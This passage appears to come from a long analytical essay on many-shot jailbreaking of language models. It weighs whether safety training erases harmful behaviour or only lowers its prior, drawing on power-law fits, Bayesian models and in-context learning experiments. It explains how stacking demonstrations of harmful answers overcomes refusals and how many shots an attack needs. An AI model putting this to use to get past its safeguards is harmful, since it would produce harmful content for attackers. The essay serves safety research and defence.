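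The researchers then imitated safety training with supervised fine-tuning on text from only one of the five processes, while the other four stood in for unwanted behavior. The fine-tuning datasets ranged from 1% to 100% of the size of five passes through the pretraining data. Smaller amounts of fine-tuning strongly changed the priors but hardly affected the models' knowledge of each process, so enough demonstrations could bring back the suppressed processes. Past a certain amount of training, the prior shifted abruptly to the favored process.

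Heavier fine-tuning also lowered the probabilities the models gave to symbols from the four disfavored processes, even after demonstrations of those processes. Enough of this training can therefore damage the behavior itself.

Larger models needed more fine-tuning before their priors shifted. The paper is less clear about how size affects knowledge. According to the main text, knowledge changed after about the same number of training examples at every size, but according to the caption of the corresponding plot, suppression was slower in larger models. In an earlier design, the researchers trained all models for the same number of steps, which exaggerated the effect of size. The small models were undertrained, so their knowledge changed faster, and fine-tuning seemed more superficial in large models than it did once the researchers matched the amount of computation.

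The other method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts to favor one over the other. The preferred text came from the favored process and the rejected text from one of the other four. DPO changed more of the models' knowledge than fine-tuning did, and it lowered the probabilities of all five processes, including the one it was meant to promote. This is a known weakness of DPO, which rewards a wider gap between the probabilities of the two texts and can widen it while lowering both.

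As DPO continued, every formula the researchers tried fitted the curves less well. The division into priors and knowledge is therefore least reliable for DPO, although developers often use preference training, which includes DPO, to make real models safe.

In this toy setting, the case for revival is fairly strong. Arora and colleagues knew that the models had learned all five processes in pretraining, and Xie and colleagues had found that a small transformer trained on the same kind of data could not learn new processes from a prompt. So when a suppressed process came back after a few demonstrations, pretraining was by far the most likely source.

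### Llama 3.1 before and after instruction tuning

Arora and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B using many-shot prompts. The prompts covered ordinary reasoning questions, yes/no questions about psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, and a new set of harmful requests based on HarmBench.

The instruction-tuned model had a lower fitted prior on every unsafe behavior than the base model, but its posterior still eventually approached the maximum, as the base model's did. Arora and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may change only the prior because developers spend too little computation on it relative to pretraining. In the toy models, too, knowledge stayed intact only under the lighter training.

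The comparison is weaker evidence than the toy experiments. Under this law, the posterior must approach its maximum whenever P⁺ is larger than P⁻ and the prior is above zero. Saturation therefore follows from the law itself, and the informative results are the height of the ceiling and the number of demonstrations needed to reach it. The two versions differed on these measures. The instruction-tuned model generally learned better from demonstrations than the base model, but not on the harmful requests, where safety training may have done more than lower the prior. The base model's performance also deteriorated in long prompts, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

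Another problem with using P⁺ to measure surviving knowledge is that researchers estimate it from answers that follow many demonstrations. If those demonstrations had taught the behavior from scratch, P⁺ could be just as high. The toy models failed Xie and colleagues' test with new processes, which makes such teaching unlikely in their case, but researchers ran no comparable test on Llama and had no version of it trained without examples of the behavior.

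The harmful answers add some uncertainty. An uncensored model wrote them, and the researchers forced each one to begin with the same few words, which the model being jailbroken could simply copy.

### Other curves fit about as well

The Bayesian law's claim to describe what happens in a model would be stronger if it fitted the data clearly better than formulas that don't mention priors or evidence. Arora and colleagues compared it with a power law of the kind Anil and colleagues used, a bounded version of that power law, and a logistic curve. They measured each formula's typical error as a fraction of the average probability, so lower is better:

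| Formula | Toy models, all data | Toy models, predicted from the first 5% of each curve | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | Seven instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.070 | 0.085 | 0.163 |
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.070 | 0.085 | 0.168 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.069 | 0.084 | 0.164 |
| Logistic | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.083 | 0.160 |

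The instruction-tuned models came from the Llama and Gemma families and ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Most differences between formulas on these models were not statistically significant. The Bayesian law had a clear advantage only in the toy models, where it best predicted the rest of a curve from its first few points. That advantage depended on how the researchers simplified the law, since the unsimplified version predicted worse than any of its rivals, with an error of 0.182.

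Arora and colleagues therefore say that a Bayesian interpretation is "compatible" with real models' behavior, and don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners. If several formulas fit equally well, the fit can't show that the quantity called a prior exists in the model. The prior may still be a useful summary of how many demonstrations it takes to produce a behavior.

### Tests of Bayesian reasoning in language models

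A more direct approach is to look for behavior that no Bayesian learner could show. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) looked for it using data whose order carries no information, such as flips of a biased coin. Many-shot demonstrations are similar, because the attacker can usually shuffle them without changing what they show.

Suppose a model is given fifty coin flips and predicts the next one. We then have it generate many continuations of the sequence and record its prediction at a later point in each. The generated flips contain no new information about the coin, so the later predictions should on average equal the original one. Statisticians call this the martingale property. If the average drifts, the model has treated its own output as evidence about the coin.

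Falck and colleagues ran this and related checks on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and several OpenAI models up to GPT-4. They used coin flips, numbers drawn from a bell curve, and short texts about imaginary patients' symptoms and diagnoses. With coin flips, most models (GPT-4 was the main exception) passed when they generated half as many flips as they had seen. Violations became more frequent when the models generated twice as many.

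Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test on the bell-curve numbers, and both models tested on the patient texts failed too. In some models, uncertainty also shrank more slowly with additional data than a Bayesian learner's would. The researchers conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

The researchers acknowledge that the tasks were small and artificial. The models are also old now, and the researchers think instruction tuning may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on coin flips than the larger GPT-3 model. In a many-shot jailbreak, the attacker supplies the demonstrations, so drift in text the model itself generates matters less. The results rule out an exact Bayesian account, but the revival reading depends only on a rough one, in which a low prior and a modest amount of evidence per demonstration together determine when the behavior appears.

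*LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) defends an approximate Bayesian account. It accepts that models change their predictions when the same examples appear in a different order, which an exact Bayesian learner wouldn't do. But it argues that the important question is how much accuracy the models lose as a result.

After 256 random binary symbols, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, made predictions that were only 0.020 bits per symbol worse than ideal Bayesian predictions. The 14-billion-parameter version's predictions were 0.011 bits worse. The researchers had first mixed 1% of a uniform distribution into the model's predictions to rule out infinite penalties.

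But with 256 observations, almost any sensible method gives similar predictions. Predictions after only a few symbols are a better test, because counting frequencies gives zero probability to any symbol that has not yet appeared. Chlon and colleagues found that Qwen's predictions were closer to the Bayesian answer than to the frequency count in this case too. This supports approximate Bayesian prediction on simple sequences, but it doesn't test whether the choice between a harmful behavior and refusal works the same way.

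Order may matter more for jailbreaks than for random symbols. In the simple odds formula, a safe demonstration subtracts the same amount of evidence wherever it appears, so adding one to a hundred harmful demonstrations should have little effect. Yet the 2026 study of single demonstrations reported that one safe demonstration at the end made the jailbreak substantially less effective, while Anil and colleagues had found that refusal demonstrations at the start helped little. The two studies used different models and prompts, so the contrast is only suggestive, but a Bayesian account of jailbreaking would probably have to give recent text more weight than early text.

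### When each demonstration counts for less

The assumption that every demonstration multiplies the odds by the same amount also looks wrong. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted a Bayesian formula to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as it adopted five personas, including psychopathy and narcissism, over up to 128 demonstrations. Without its term for interventions on the model's internal activity, the formula is

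log posterior odds = b + g × N^h

where b stands for the log prior odds, N is the number of demonstrations, g sets the strength of the evidence, and h is below 1. Later demonstrations therefore add less than earlier ones. The formula predicted the model's behavior in conditions held out from the fitting with an average correlation of 0.98, though it worked best on averages over many prompts.

If each demonstration adds less evidence than the one before, cutting the prior protects the model better than the worked example suggests. Suppose h is one half, and the odds start at 1 to 100 and become even at exactly 7 demonstrations. After a thousandfold cut in the prior, the attacker needs two and a half times as much evidence, which takes about six times as many demonstrations, or about 44. The attack still succeeds eventually, but each further cut of the same size increases the number of demonstrations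 needed by more than the last.

Bigelow and colleagues also tried the formula on a task that the model could hardly have learned in pretraining. The model had to classify sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, but the researchers had permuted the labels, so it had to learn from the demonstrations what each label now meant. The results were similar. A Bayesian formula can thus describe both the return of a suppressed persona and the learning of permuted labels, so a good fit to a jailbreak doesn't show which of the two is happening.

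## What demonstrations can teach a model from scratch

Bigelow and colleagues' results with permuted labels already suggested that a prompt can teach a model a rule absent from its pretraining text. Other researchers have tested this more directly, mostly on harmless classification tasks, by removing or reversing any help from pretraining. Large models can learn many new rules this way, often from fewer demonstrations than a jailbreak uses, but some things are much harder to teach through a prompt than others.

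### Recognizing a task and learning one

Suppose a prompt contains film reviews, each followed by the word "positive" or "negative". A model may recognize this as sentiment classification, which appeared many times in its pretraining data, and classify the last review as it would have without the examples (task recognition). Or it may learn from the examples which reviews go with which label (task learning). Task recognition is enough when the labels have their usual meanings, but if the labels are meaningless, the model needs task learning to produce the right answers.

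Pan and colleagues separated the two abilities by changing the labels and leaving the inputs alone:

| Condition | Labels in the demonstrations | What can help the model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The usual words, each with the right input | Recognition and learning |
| Random | The usual words, assigned at random | Recognition only |
| Abstract | Numbers, letters or symbols, used consistently | Learning only |

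The researchers formally define recognition as prediction that depends on the inputs and the labels only as two separate lists, so shuffling the pairs would not change the prediction. In the abstract condition, they also removed any wording that named the task. They reassigned the labels to classes for each prompt, because even "0" turned out to be somewhat associated with "negative".

The experiments covered 16 classification datasets and three families of base models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. With random labels, the smallest GPT-3 model beat chance by about 10 percentage points after eight demonstrations, and using larger models or more demonstrations improved accuracy little. With abstract labels, small models gained little from extra demonstrations, but large ones improved steadily. After 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models tested did as well with abstract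 labels as with correct ones. The gains were smaller on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Many-shot jailbreaks also keep getting stronger with more demonstrations, but task recognition could produce this pattern as well as task learning. Pan and colleagues' models needed only a few examples to recognize sentiment classification because nothing in the models opposed it. If safety training has made a behavior very improbable, the Bayesian account predicts that even recognizing it will take many demonstrations.

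The task was also only partly new to the models. They could presumably already tell praise from complaint, and the demonstrations taught them which label to use for each.

### Demonstrations that contradict pretraining

When labels are abstract, a model's earlier habits don't favor any answer, whereas a jailbreak has to work against those habits. Flipped labels are a closer comparison to a jailbreak. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models prompts with 16 demonstrations per class, labeling positive reviews "negative" and negative reviews "positive". They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that had learned the reversal perfectly would score close to zero.

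The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% with ordinary labels in the demonstrations to 22.5% with flipped ones. Small models hardly changed their answers. The original GPT-3 models, even the largest, fell no further than random guessing, so the demonstrations weakened their tendency to give the ordinary labels but didn't teach them to give the flipped ones.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, dispute that models fully override their pretraining. They gave Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon models as many demonstrations as the context window allowed, and measured both which labels the models chose and how certain they were. The models learned to choose flipped labels more often than chance, but their certainty leveled off below what they reached with ordinary labels. The researchers concluded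 that demonstrations could not remove the preferences learned in pretraining.

The two groups partly disagree about what counts as overriding. Jerry Wei and colleagues checked whether the model's chosen label changed, while Kossen and colleagues also required the model to become as certain of the new rule as it had been of the old one. The weaker standard is usually the relevant one for jailbreaks, because a harmful answer does the same damage even if the model nearly refused.

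Kossen and colleagues' prompts were also short by later standards, because Llama 2 could take in only 4,096 tokens. In 2024, Agarwal and colleagues used far longer prompts and reported that many-shot prompts, unlike few-shot ones, can override biases from pretraining. Anil and colleagues summarize that work as finding that it often takes very many demonstrations before adding more stops helping much.

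It is still hard to get smaller models to follow reversed labels with only a few demonstrations. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters up to eight demonstrations with flipped labels. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct matched the flipped sentiment labels about 52% of the time, which is roughly chance. Krishna Kumar concludes that such prompts cannot change what labels mean for models of this size.

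That conclusion is too strong. Accuracy on the true sentiment labels fell by 5 to 10 points after one flipped demonstration and by more than 40 after eight, so the model was still moving towards the flipped rule when the experiment stopped. The paper's main statistic, an override rate of exactly zero, doesn't support the conclusion either, because it counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible.

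Fine-tuning seems to be better than prompting at teaching a model from scratch. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that in-context learning alone "struggles severely" with flipped labels, while methods that include fine-tuning do significantly better. So even if a long prompt resembles fine-tuning, it may not be as powerful.

Training after pretraining also affects what models learn from demonstrations. With all labels flipped, Google's PaLM base models scored as low as 31%, but their instruction-tuned versions never fell below chance. The tuned models were still better at learning meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar". Instruction tuning evidently made them better at learning from demonstrations in general, but more resistant to ones that contradicted the usual meanings of words. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023)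 found that fine-tuning models to treat labels as arbitrary symbols restored their ability to follow flipped labels, even though this training included no flipped labels.

### Tasks that pretraining could not have contained

Kossen and colleagues also built a task that no model could have seen in training. They collected private messages that two of them had exchanged and tested whether models could identify who wrote each one. A model could have learned from training that people's writing styles differ, but not how these two people write. Given labeled examples, all but one of the models beat chance, and larger Llama 2 models did better than smaller ones. This is good evidence that demonstrations can provide information about a task that is absent from the model's weights.

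In their other tests, models learned meaningless labels more slowly than ordinary labels but faster than flipped ones. An existing preference therefore speeds up learning when the demonstrations agree with it and slows learning when they contradict it. Measuring latent behavior by savings relies on the same reasoning.

Arithmetic provides a harder test, because a model has strong habits to overcome and must then carry out a new procedure. In *MatheMagic* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025), the researchers took ordinary sums and changed the rules. In one version, "+" means multiplication, so 123 + 10 equals 1,230. Another reverses the digits of every number before the calculation and then reverses the result. The models had to infer the rule from examples and apply it to a new sum. Averaged over nine such changes, accuracy was as follows:

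| Model | 0 examples | 8 examples | 64 examples | 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.8% | 73.3% | 83.3% | 87.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 40.3% | 44.3% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.8% | 40.8% | 46.8% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.0% | 29.1% | 34.7% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 17.4% | 19.4% | 19.4% | 16.9% |

Scores start near 20% because the ordinary answer is right for about a fifth of the questions. GPT-5, which reasons at length before answering, learned most of what it would from the first 32 or so examples. The smallest models learned nothing. More examples could also lower accuracy, which dropped sharply for Llama 3 8B after 128 examples.

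With few examples, models tended to make errors by falling back on standard arithmetic. With more, they made new kinds of mistakes in applying the altered rule. The demonstrations thus stopped models from using standard arithmetic more easily than they taught them the new procedure. If jailbreaks work similarly, demonstrations could stop a model's refusals long before they could teach it to do anything complicated.

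Examples were also an inefficient way to convey a rule. Most models did better when O'Brien and colleagues stated the rule than when they gave 512 examples without it. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, scored 71.4% with the rule alone. GPT-5 was an exception, scoring 83.7% with the rule alone and 87.2% with the 512 examples. An attacker can't rely on stating the rule, because safety training prepares models to refuse plain instructions to behave harmfully.

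### When the prompt contains the answer but the model can't use it

A model may take in new information from a prompt and still fail to use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) arranged unrelated words on a grid that the models were not shown. They gave the models a long sequence in which each word was a neighbor on the grid of the one before. Then they added about ten demonstrations of a rule, such as moving two squares down, and asked the models to apply it to another word.

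The open models mostly did badly. They were about 40% accurate on the smaller grid and less accurate on most other versions, even though measurements of their internal activity showed that they had encoded the layout. When given the position of every word explicitly, some models scored above 75% on the smaller grid, so inferring the rule was only part of the difficulty. Leading reasoning models did somewhat better but were still unreliable.

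*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) replies that models can solve this task if the prompt includes suitable few-shot demonstrations. If that result holds up, the original failure is better evidence of how much models need to be shown in a prompt than of what they can learn from one.

Models did poorly on more realistic material in early 2026. *CL-bench* (2026) contains 1,899 tasks that require new knowledge supplied in the prompt, and GPT-5.1, the best model tested, solved 23.7% of them. Newer models may well do better. In a more mathematical setting, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) found in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* that transformers failed to learn polynomial functions from examples when the data differed from their training data, even though the examples fully determined the answer.

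These failures make it less likely that a prompt could teach a model a long technical procedure unlike anything it knew, but they don't imply that insults would be hard to teach. There is also little evidence about long free-text answers because most many-shot evaluations use classification tasks, as Yan, Ling and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIR-Bench*.

### New behavior from familiar parts

Theorists have often favored recognition. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) prove in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* that models can learn certain tasks efficiently from a prompt, and they describe the process as "more about identifying the task than about learning it". But their proof assumes that pretraining text is a mixture of tasks and that the prompt demonstrates one of them. Like the theory of Xie and colleagues, it has little bearing on tasks outside the mixture.

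Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, consider tasks that had zero probability in pretraining. A Bayesian model cannot select such a task however many demonstrations it is given. It may still be able to perform the task in steps, provided that each step is a task it learned in pretraining. Errors accumulate, so one step that the model does badly can spoil the result. The theory assumes the division into steps and doesn't explain how a model would find it from demonstrations.

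The altered arithmetic shows how a model might combine skills it already has to do something new. A model that has never seen reversed addition can reverse the digits, add as usual, and reverse the result. Likewise, a model that has read insults in novels and answers in encyclopedias has both parts it needs to answer a question insultingly, even if it has never seen an insulting answer.

For judging safety training, this is better described as new learning than as revival. The model learned the parts in pretraining but got the combination from the prompt. A control model trained on the same novels and encyclopedias could combine the parts just as easily, so the result would not be evidence that safety training had left a previously learned behavior in place.

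### Which parts of a jailbreak could be new

The premise that the demonstrations did not teach the model to insult now looks very hard to defend. The largest models in Pan and colleagues' study needed about 16 demonstrations to learn arbitrary labels, well within the range over which Claude 2.0 took up insults. The rule "insult whoever asks" is also simpler than a labeling rule, because it applies to every question alike. A model with a normal vocabulary could plausibly learn it from the prompt alone. Claude 2.0's insults therefore don't prove that it was reviving an old behavior, though it may have been.

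Willingness to answer harmful requests is closer to what the flipped-label experiments tested. Safety training pairs such requests with refusals, and the attacker's demonstrations pair them with answers. The results of Jerry Wei and colleagues suggest that a large model could learn this reversal even without an older habit of answering. But a base model does have such a habit, whereas it presumably has no comparable habit of calling good films bad. The flipped-label results therefore show that new learning could explain the change in willingness, but not that it does.

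A fact that the prompt neither contains nor implies, however, must come from the model's weights. But a model can work out an answer from facts it has. GPT-5 combined a rule from the prompt with ordinary arithmetic to correctly answer altered sums that it had very probably never seen. A correct harmful answer therefore doesn't prove that the model had memorized that answer, though GPT-5 couldn't have used the rule without knowing arithmetic.

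Demonstrations can also help a model retrieve facts. Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024) found in *Memorization in In-Context Learning* that prompts with demonstrations usually brought out more memorized training data than prompts without them. The demonstrations' inputs were the most effective element, even with the labels removed. In a jailbreak, the invented questions might therefore help the model recall related material, whatever the invented answers contain.

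### Why larger models often need fewer demonstrations

Anil and colleagues attacked models of several sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, all of which had gone through reinforcement learning. The larger models generally needed fewer demonstrations to reach a given probability of a harmful answer, and adding demonstrations raised that probability faster than in smaller models. The researchers warned that larger models might therefore be more vulnerable to the attack.

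Size did not have this effect on every task. For an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, the same researchers fitted a formula with separate terms for demonstrations and size:

NLL(n, N) = Cₙ(1 + n/n₀)^(−αₙ) + C_N(1 + N/N₀)^(−α_N)

Here n is the number of demonstrations, N is the number of parameters, and the other symbols are fitted constants. Since N does not appear in the first term, a larger model has a lower NLL at every n but gains no more from each additional demonstration than a smaller one. The formula did not fit the psychopathy questions, but it did fit results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Larger models therefore do not always learn faster from a prompt.

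Both readings can explain why size helps in the cases where it does. On the revival reading, a larger model has learned rare kinds of text, including harmful ones, more thoroughly. It might give them a higher prior or distinguish them more sharply from ordinary text. On the new-learning reading, a larger model is better at picking up rules from examples, as it was in the experiments with abstract and flipped labels.

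The simple odds formula shows why the number of demonstrations can't settle this. In the earlier example, the model's prior odds were 1 to 100 and doubled with each demonstration, reaching even odds by the seventh. Suppose a larger model reaches even odds by the fifth. Its prior odds might be 1 to 25 and still double with each demonstration, or they might be 1 to 100 and triple. In the second case, each demonstration could have more effect because the model remembers harmful text better or because it is better at learning in general.

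Pan and colleagues found that recognition hardly improves with model size, but this is weak evidence for new learning because their recognition tasks were easy, which left larger models little room to improve on small ones. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) found that larger models override pretraining biases more readily and that incorrect labels in a prompt affect them more. This fits a general tendency to follow the examples in a prompt, whether or not they are harmful.

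It is also hard to change one ability without changing the other. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) measured recognition and learning at successive points in the pretraining of several open models. One often improved while the other got worse, but this trade-off was generally weaker in larger models. A larger model may therefore be better at both.

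To help explain why larger models need fewer demonstrations to be jailbroken, researchers could teach the same family of models a harmless, arbitrary habit, such as ending every answer with a particular invented word. If larger models also needed fewer demonstrations to learn this habit, by about the same factor as for the jailbreak, general learning ability would be enough to explain the effect of size. If size made a much bigger difference for the jailbreak, something specific to harmful behavior would have to explain the rest.

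### What would count as teaching a new harmful behavior

The experiments on new learning taught harmless rules, while the jailbreak experiments used harmful behavior that had precedents in pretraining. To show clearly that demonstrations can teach new harmful behavior, researchers would need a harmful behavior that appears in no training text. Such a behavior is hard to find because people recognize harm largely by its resemblance to lying, cruelty or some other familiar wrong.

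A partial solution is to invent the rule that determines when the model causes harm. Suppose visitors to a fictional museum ask for its closing time, and the assistant in the demonstrations gives a false time to everyone whose ticket number ends in 3. No model would have learned this rule in pretraining. A convincing test would include at least the following:

- Without demonstrations, the model gives the right time to all visitors, and the negative log-likelihood of a false answer is no lower for tickets ending in 3.
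- After the demonstrations, it misleads only the visitors the rule picks out, including ones with ticket numbers and questions that did not appear in the prompt.
- The effect disappears when the false answers in the demonstrations go to visitors at random, and when harmless text of the same length replaces the demonstrations.

A model that passed would have learned a new harmful rule from its prompt, but its readiness to mislead people might still have come from pretraining, where it had certainly read about lies. Researchers could test for this by adding a harmless rule of the same form, in which the assistant mentions the weather to visitors whose ticket numbers end in 3. In Kossen and colleagues' experiments, models learned a rule faster when it agreed with an existing preference and more slowly when it went against one. Learning the lying rule faster than the weather rule would therefore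 suggest a surviving tendency to deceive.

If the model learned the lying rule more slowly, the result would be harder to interpret. Safety training might have erased the tendency to lie, or it might only have made lying improbable while leaving the tendency in the weights. The museum test alone can't distinguish these cases. Researchers would also need a model that had never learned to mislead people, which they could get only by controlling its pretraining data.

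## How safety training changes the effect of added demonstrations

If safety training erased a behavior, demonstrations should bring it back more slowly than before, or not at all. If training only made the behavior less likely, demonstrations should bring it back at the old rate from a lower starting point. Anil and colleagues tested this by measuring the attack's strength at several stages of safety training, and found that training changed the starting point but left the rate about the same. Researchers later changed the rate in a small open model. We can't safely conclude from the earlier result that the behavior survived training, or from the later one that it was removed.

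### The power law and its parameters

On every kind of question in their study, Anil and colleagues found that the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a harmful answer fell with the number of demonstrations, n, according to a power law:

NLL = C n^(−α) + K

C sets the height of the curve, α sets how fast it falls, and K is the floor it approaches as n grows. If K is zero, taking logarithms gives

log NLL = log C − α log n

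When K is zero, this is a straight line on a log-log plot, with intercept log C and slope −α. Each doubling of the demonstrations then multiplies the NLL by 2^(−α). If α is 0.5, the NLL falls by about 29% per doubling, and if α is 0, adding demonstrations has no effect. When K is above zero, the line bends and levels off.

Anil and colleagues treat the intercept as a measure of how likely the harmful answer is without any demonstrations. That is only roughly right, because the line meets the axis at one demonstration, and for an empty prompt the formula gives an infinite NLL. They also tried a bounded version that avoids the problem:

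NLL = C(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K

With no demonstrations, this gives C + K. The constant n_c sets roughly how many demonstrations are needed before the curve approximates the simple power law. The bounded version fit the results on the psychopathy questions well, even for short prompts.

A higher floor, K, would be the best outcome for a developer. If K were 4.6 for a one-word answer, the model would typically give that answer a probability of no more than about 1%, no matter how long the prompt was. K is harder to interpret for long answers, because even a fully compliant model would rarely produce the experimenters' chosen paragraph word for word and so could have a large K.

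The length of the answers also affects the slope. For harmful requests, the NLL axis of the published plot runs from about 400 to 560 over 1 to 64 demonstrations, so if K is zero, α can't be much above 0.1. On the personality questions, which have one-word answers, the NLL fell much more steeply, across several powers of ten. The four categories of harmful request had similar exponents despite their different content.

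### Ordinary safety training raises the intercept

Anil and colleagues studied how safety training changes the curve by testing models at successive points in supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both kinds of training used general conversations meant to make the model helpful, harmless and honest. They measured insults during both, and also measured deceptive requests during reinforcement learning. In each case, the curve's intercept rose as training went on, but its exponent did not fall.

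Safety training increases the intercept on a plot of NLL, because it makes a harmful answer to a prompt without demonstrations less probable, and a less probable answer has a higher NLL. The researchers describe this correctly in their main text, but in one figure caption they write that training will "decrease the intercept".

Reinforcement learning can also make a model generally more confident, which would raise the NLL of any answer it disfavors. To check this, the researchers recalculated the insult results for Claude 2.0 at several temperatures. Changing the temperature makes all of a model's probabilities more even or more extreme. The best temperature lowered the curve far less than reinforcement learning had raised it, so overconfidence isn't the main reason for the higher intercept.

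The exponent did not fall, but it may have risen, which matters for the weakened-refusal reading. Under that reading, the curves for lightly and heavily trained models should converge as the prompt gets longer. Parallel curves would mean that the added protection persists, at least over the few dozen demonstrations in these plots. Anil and colleagues give no error bars, explaining that they were describing trends and preferred to use their computing budget for more datasets. Without error bars, a small change in slope would be hard to detect.

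### Training on the attack itself

General safety training may contain few prompts that look like a many-shot attack, so Anil and colleagues also trained on the attack directly. Their supervised fine-tuning prompts contained 1 to 10 demonstrations. The demonstrated questions, demonstrated answers and final question could each be harmful or harmless, giving eight combinations, but the final answer was always harmless. They trained on up to about a billion tokens and then tested with up to 30 demonstrations.

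Safety training made a harmful answer less likely before any demonstrations were added, but adding demonstrations still raised its probability at about the same rate as before the training.

For harmless answers, the slope fell to zero. Before this training, demonstrations of harmless answers made another harmless answer more likely, presumably in part because they showed the model what such answers looked like in this dataset. After enough training, the model already gave such answers without demonstrations, so adding them had no further effect. In the Bayesian account, its prior on the harmless behavior was already close to one. The model could still learn in context, because demonstrations of harmful answers still made it more likely to give another.

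Reinforcement learning on attack prompts gave similar results for harmful answers. The researchers started with a smaller Claude 2.0 model that had not yet had reinforcement learning, and replaced the usual harmlessness prompts with many-shot attacks of up to 10 demonstrations. A preference model, which scores answers during training, penalized harmful ones. Training raised the intercept but did not change the exponent. Replacing up to half of the full training mix with attack prompts made no qualitative difference.

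The intercepts may overstate how much more reluctant the model became to give harmful answers. During reinforcement learning, the NLL of harmless answers rose too, even though the training rewarded them. Anil and colleagues think the model's writing style had drifted away from the answers in their test set. The same drift could account for part of the rise in the NLL of harmful answers.

They also saw no significant change in K under any of this training. They conclude that an effective fix would have to lower the slope or raise the floor, and that none of their training did either.

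### Why an unchanged slope fits both readings

On the revival reading, the unchanged slope is a sign that the model still knows the harmful behavior. Arora and colleagues reached the same conclusion about Llama 3.1 from a different formula. (They also use the letter K, but for how efficiently the model learns from each demonstration, not for a floor.)

The new-learning reading predicts an unchanged slope just as readily, provided that safety training leaves the model's general ability to learn from examples intact.

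Anil and colleagues also gave the base model behind Claude 2.0 many-shot prompts from six collections of harmless questions, on subjects such as logic, trivia and common sense, and the NLL of the right answer again fell as a power law. They take this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking relies on the same mechanisms as other in-context learning. That seems right, but in-context learning includes recognizing familiar tasks as well as learning new ones, and trivia questions are already familiar to a base model.

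The power law may not require anything specific to language. The researchers analyzed a simplified model in which each demonstration produces a vector, a single attention head averages the vectors, and the rest of the network computes its answer from that average. The random error in an average of n vectors shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The researchers show that the expected success rate then approaches its limit with an error proportional to 1/n, which is itself a power law. The derivation does not depend on whether the demonstrated behavior appeared in the network's training. The researchers left the question of whether real models do anything like this to future work.

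Changes unrelated to stored behavior can also move the intercept without changing the slope much. On the insult questions, Anil and colleagues swapped the user and assistant labels, translated them into another language, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". Each change shifted the curve with little effect on its slope, and generally made the attack somewhat more effective. Because the wording of the prompt can produce such a shift, the shift isn't specific evidence that safety training lowered the prior and left the knowledge intact.

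To make the slope more informative, researchers could measure how fast a model picks up a harmless, arbitrary habit, such as ending each answer with an invented word, before and after the same safety training. If the slope for insults fell while the slope for the invented word stayed the same, the training would have affected insults specifically. If neither slope changed, both readings would still be possible.

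### Added shots or multiplied shots

The power law and the simple Bayesian model do disagree about how much further safety training helps. Suppose an attack counts as successful once the NLL drops to some target value T. With K = 0, the power law gives the number of demonstrations needed as

n = (C / T)^(1/α)

With α = 0.5, the exponent 1/α is 2, so doubling C quadruples the number of demonstrations needed. In the Bayesian model with two behaviors, a given cut in the prior odds adds the same number of demonstrations regardless of how many were needed before.

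The next table uses invented numbers to compare them. After one demonstration, the harmful answer is about 55 times less likely in each row than in the row above. T is 1, which corresponds to a probability of about 37%. In the Bayesian column, each demonstration doubles the odds, and the harmful answer follows whenever the harmful behavior is selected.

| Probability after one demonstration | C | Shots needed, power law with α = 0.5 | Shots needed, Bayesian model |
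|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 4 | 16 | 6 |
| 0.03% | 8 | 64 | 12 |
| 0.0006% | 12 | 144 | 18 |
| 0.00001% | 16 | 256 | 24 |

In the Bayesian column, an attacker can undo each round of training with six more demonstrations. In the power-law column, each round forces the attacker to add more demonstrations than the last, and the attack soon no longer fits in the context window. A smaller α makes the increase steeper. At α = 0.1, raising C by 10% multiplies the demonstrations needed by about 2.6, and doubling C multiplies them by 1,024.

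Anil and colleagues accept that a higher intercept might be enough to protect a model with a limited context window. They don't trust it as a long-term solution, because combining many-shot prompts with another jailbreak can lower the intercept. This reduces the number of demonstrations needed as steeply as raising the intercept increases it.

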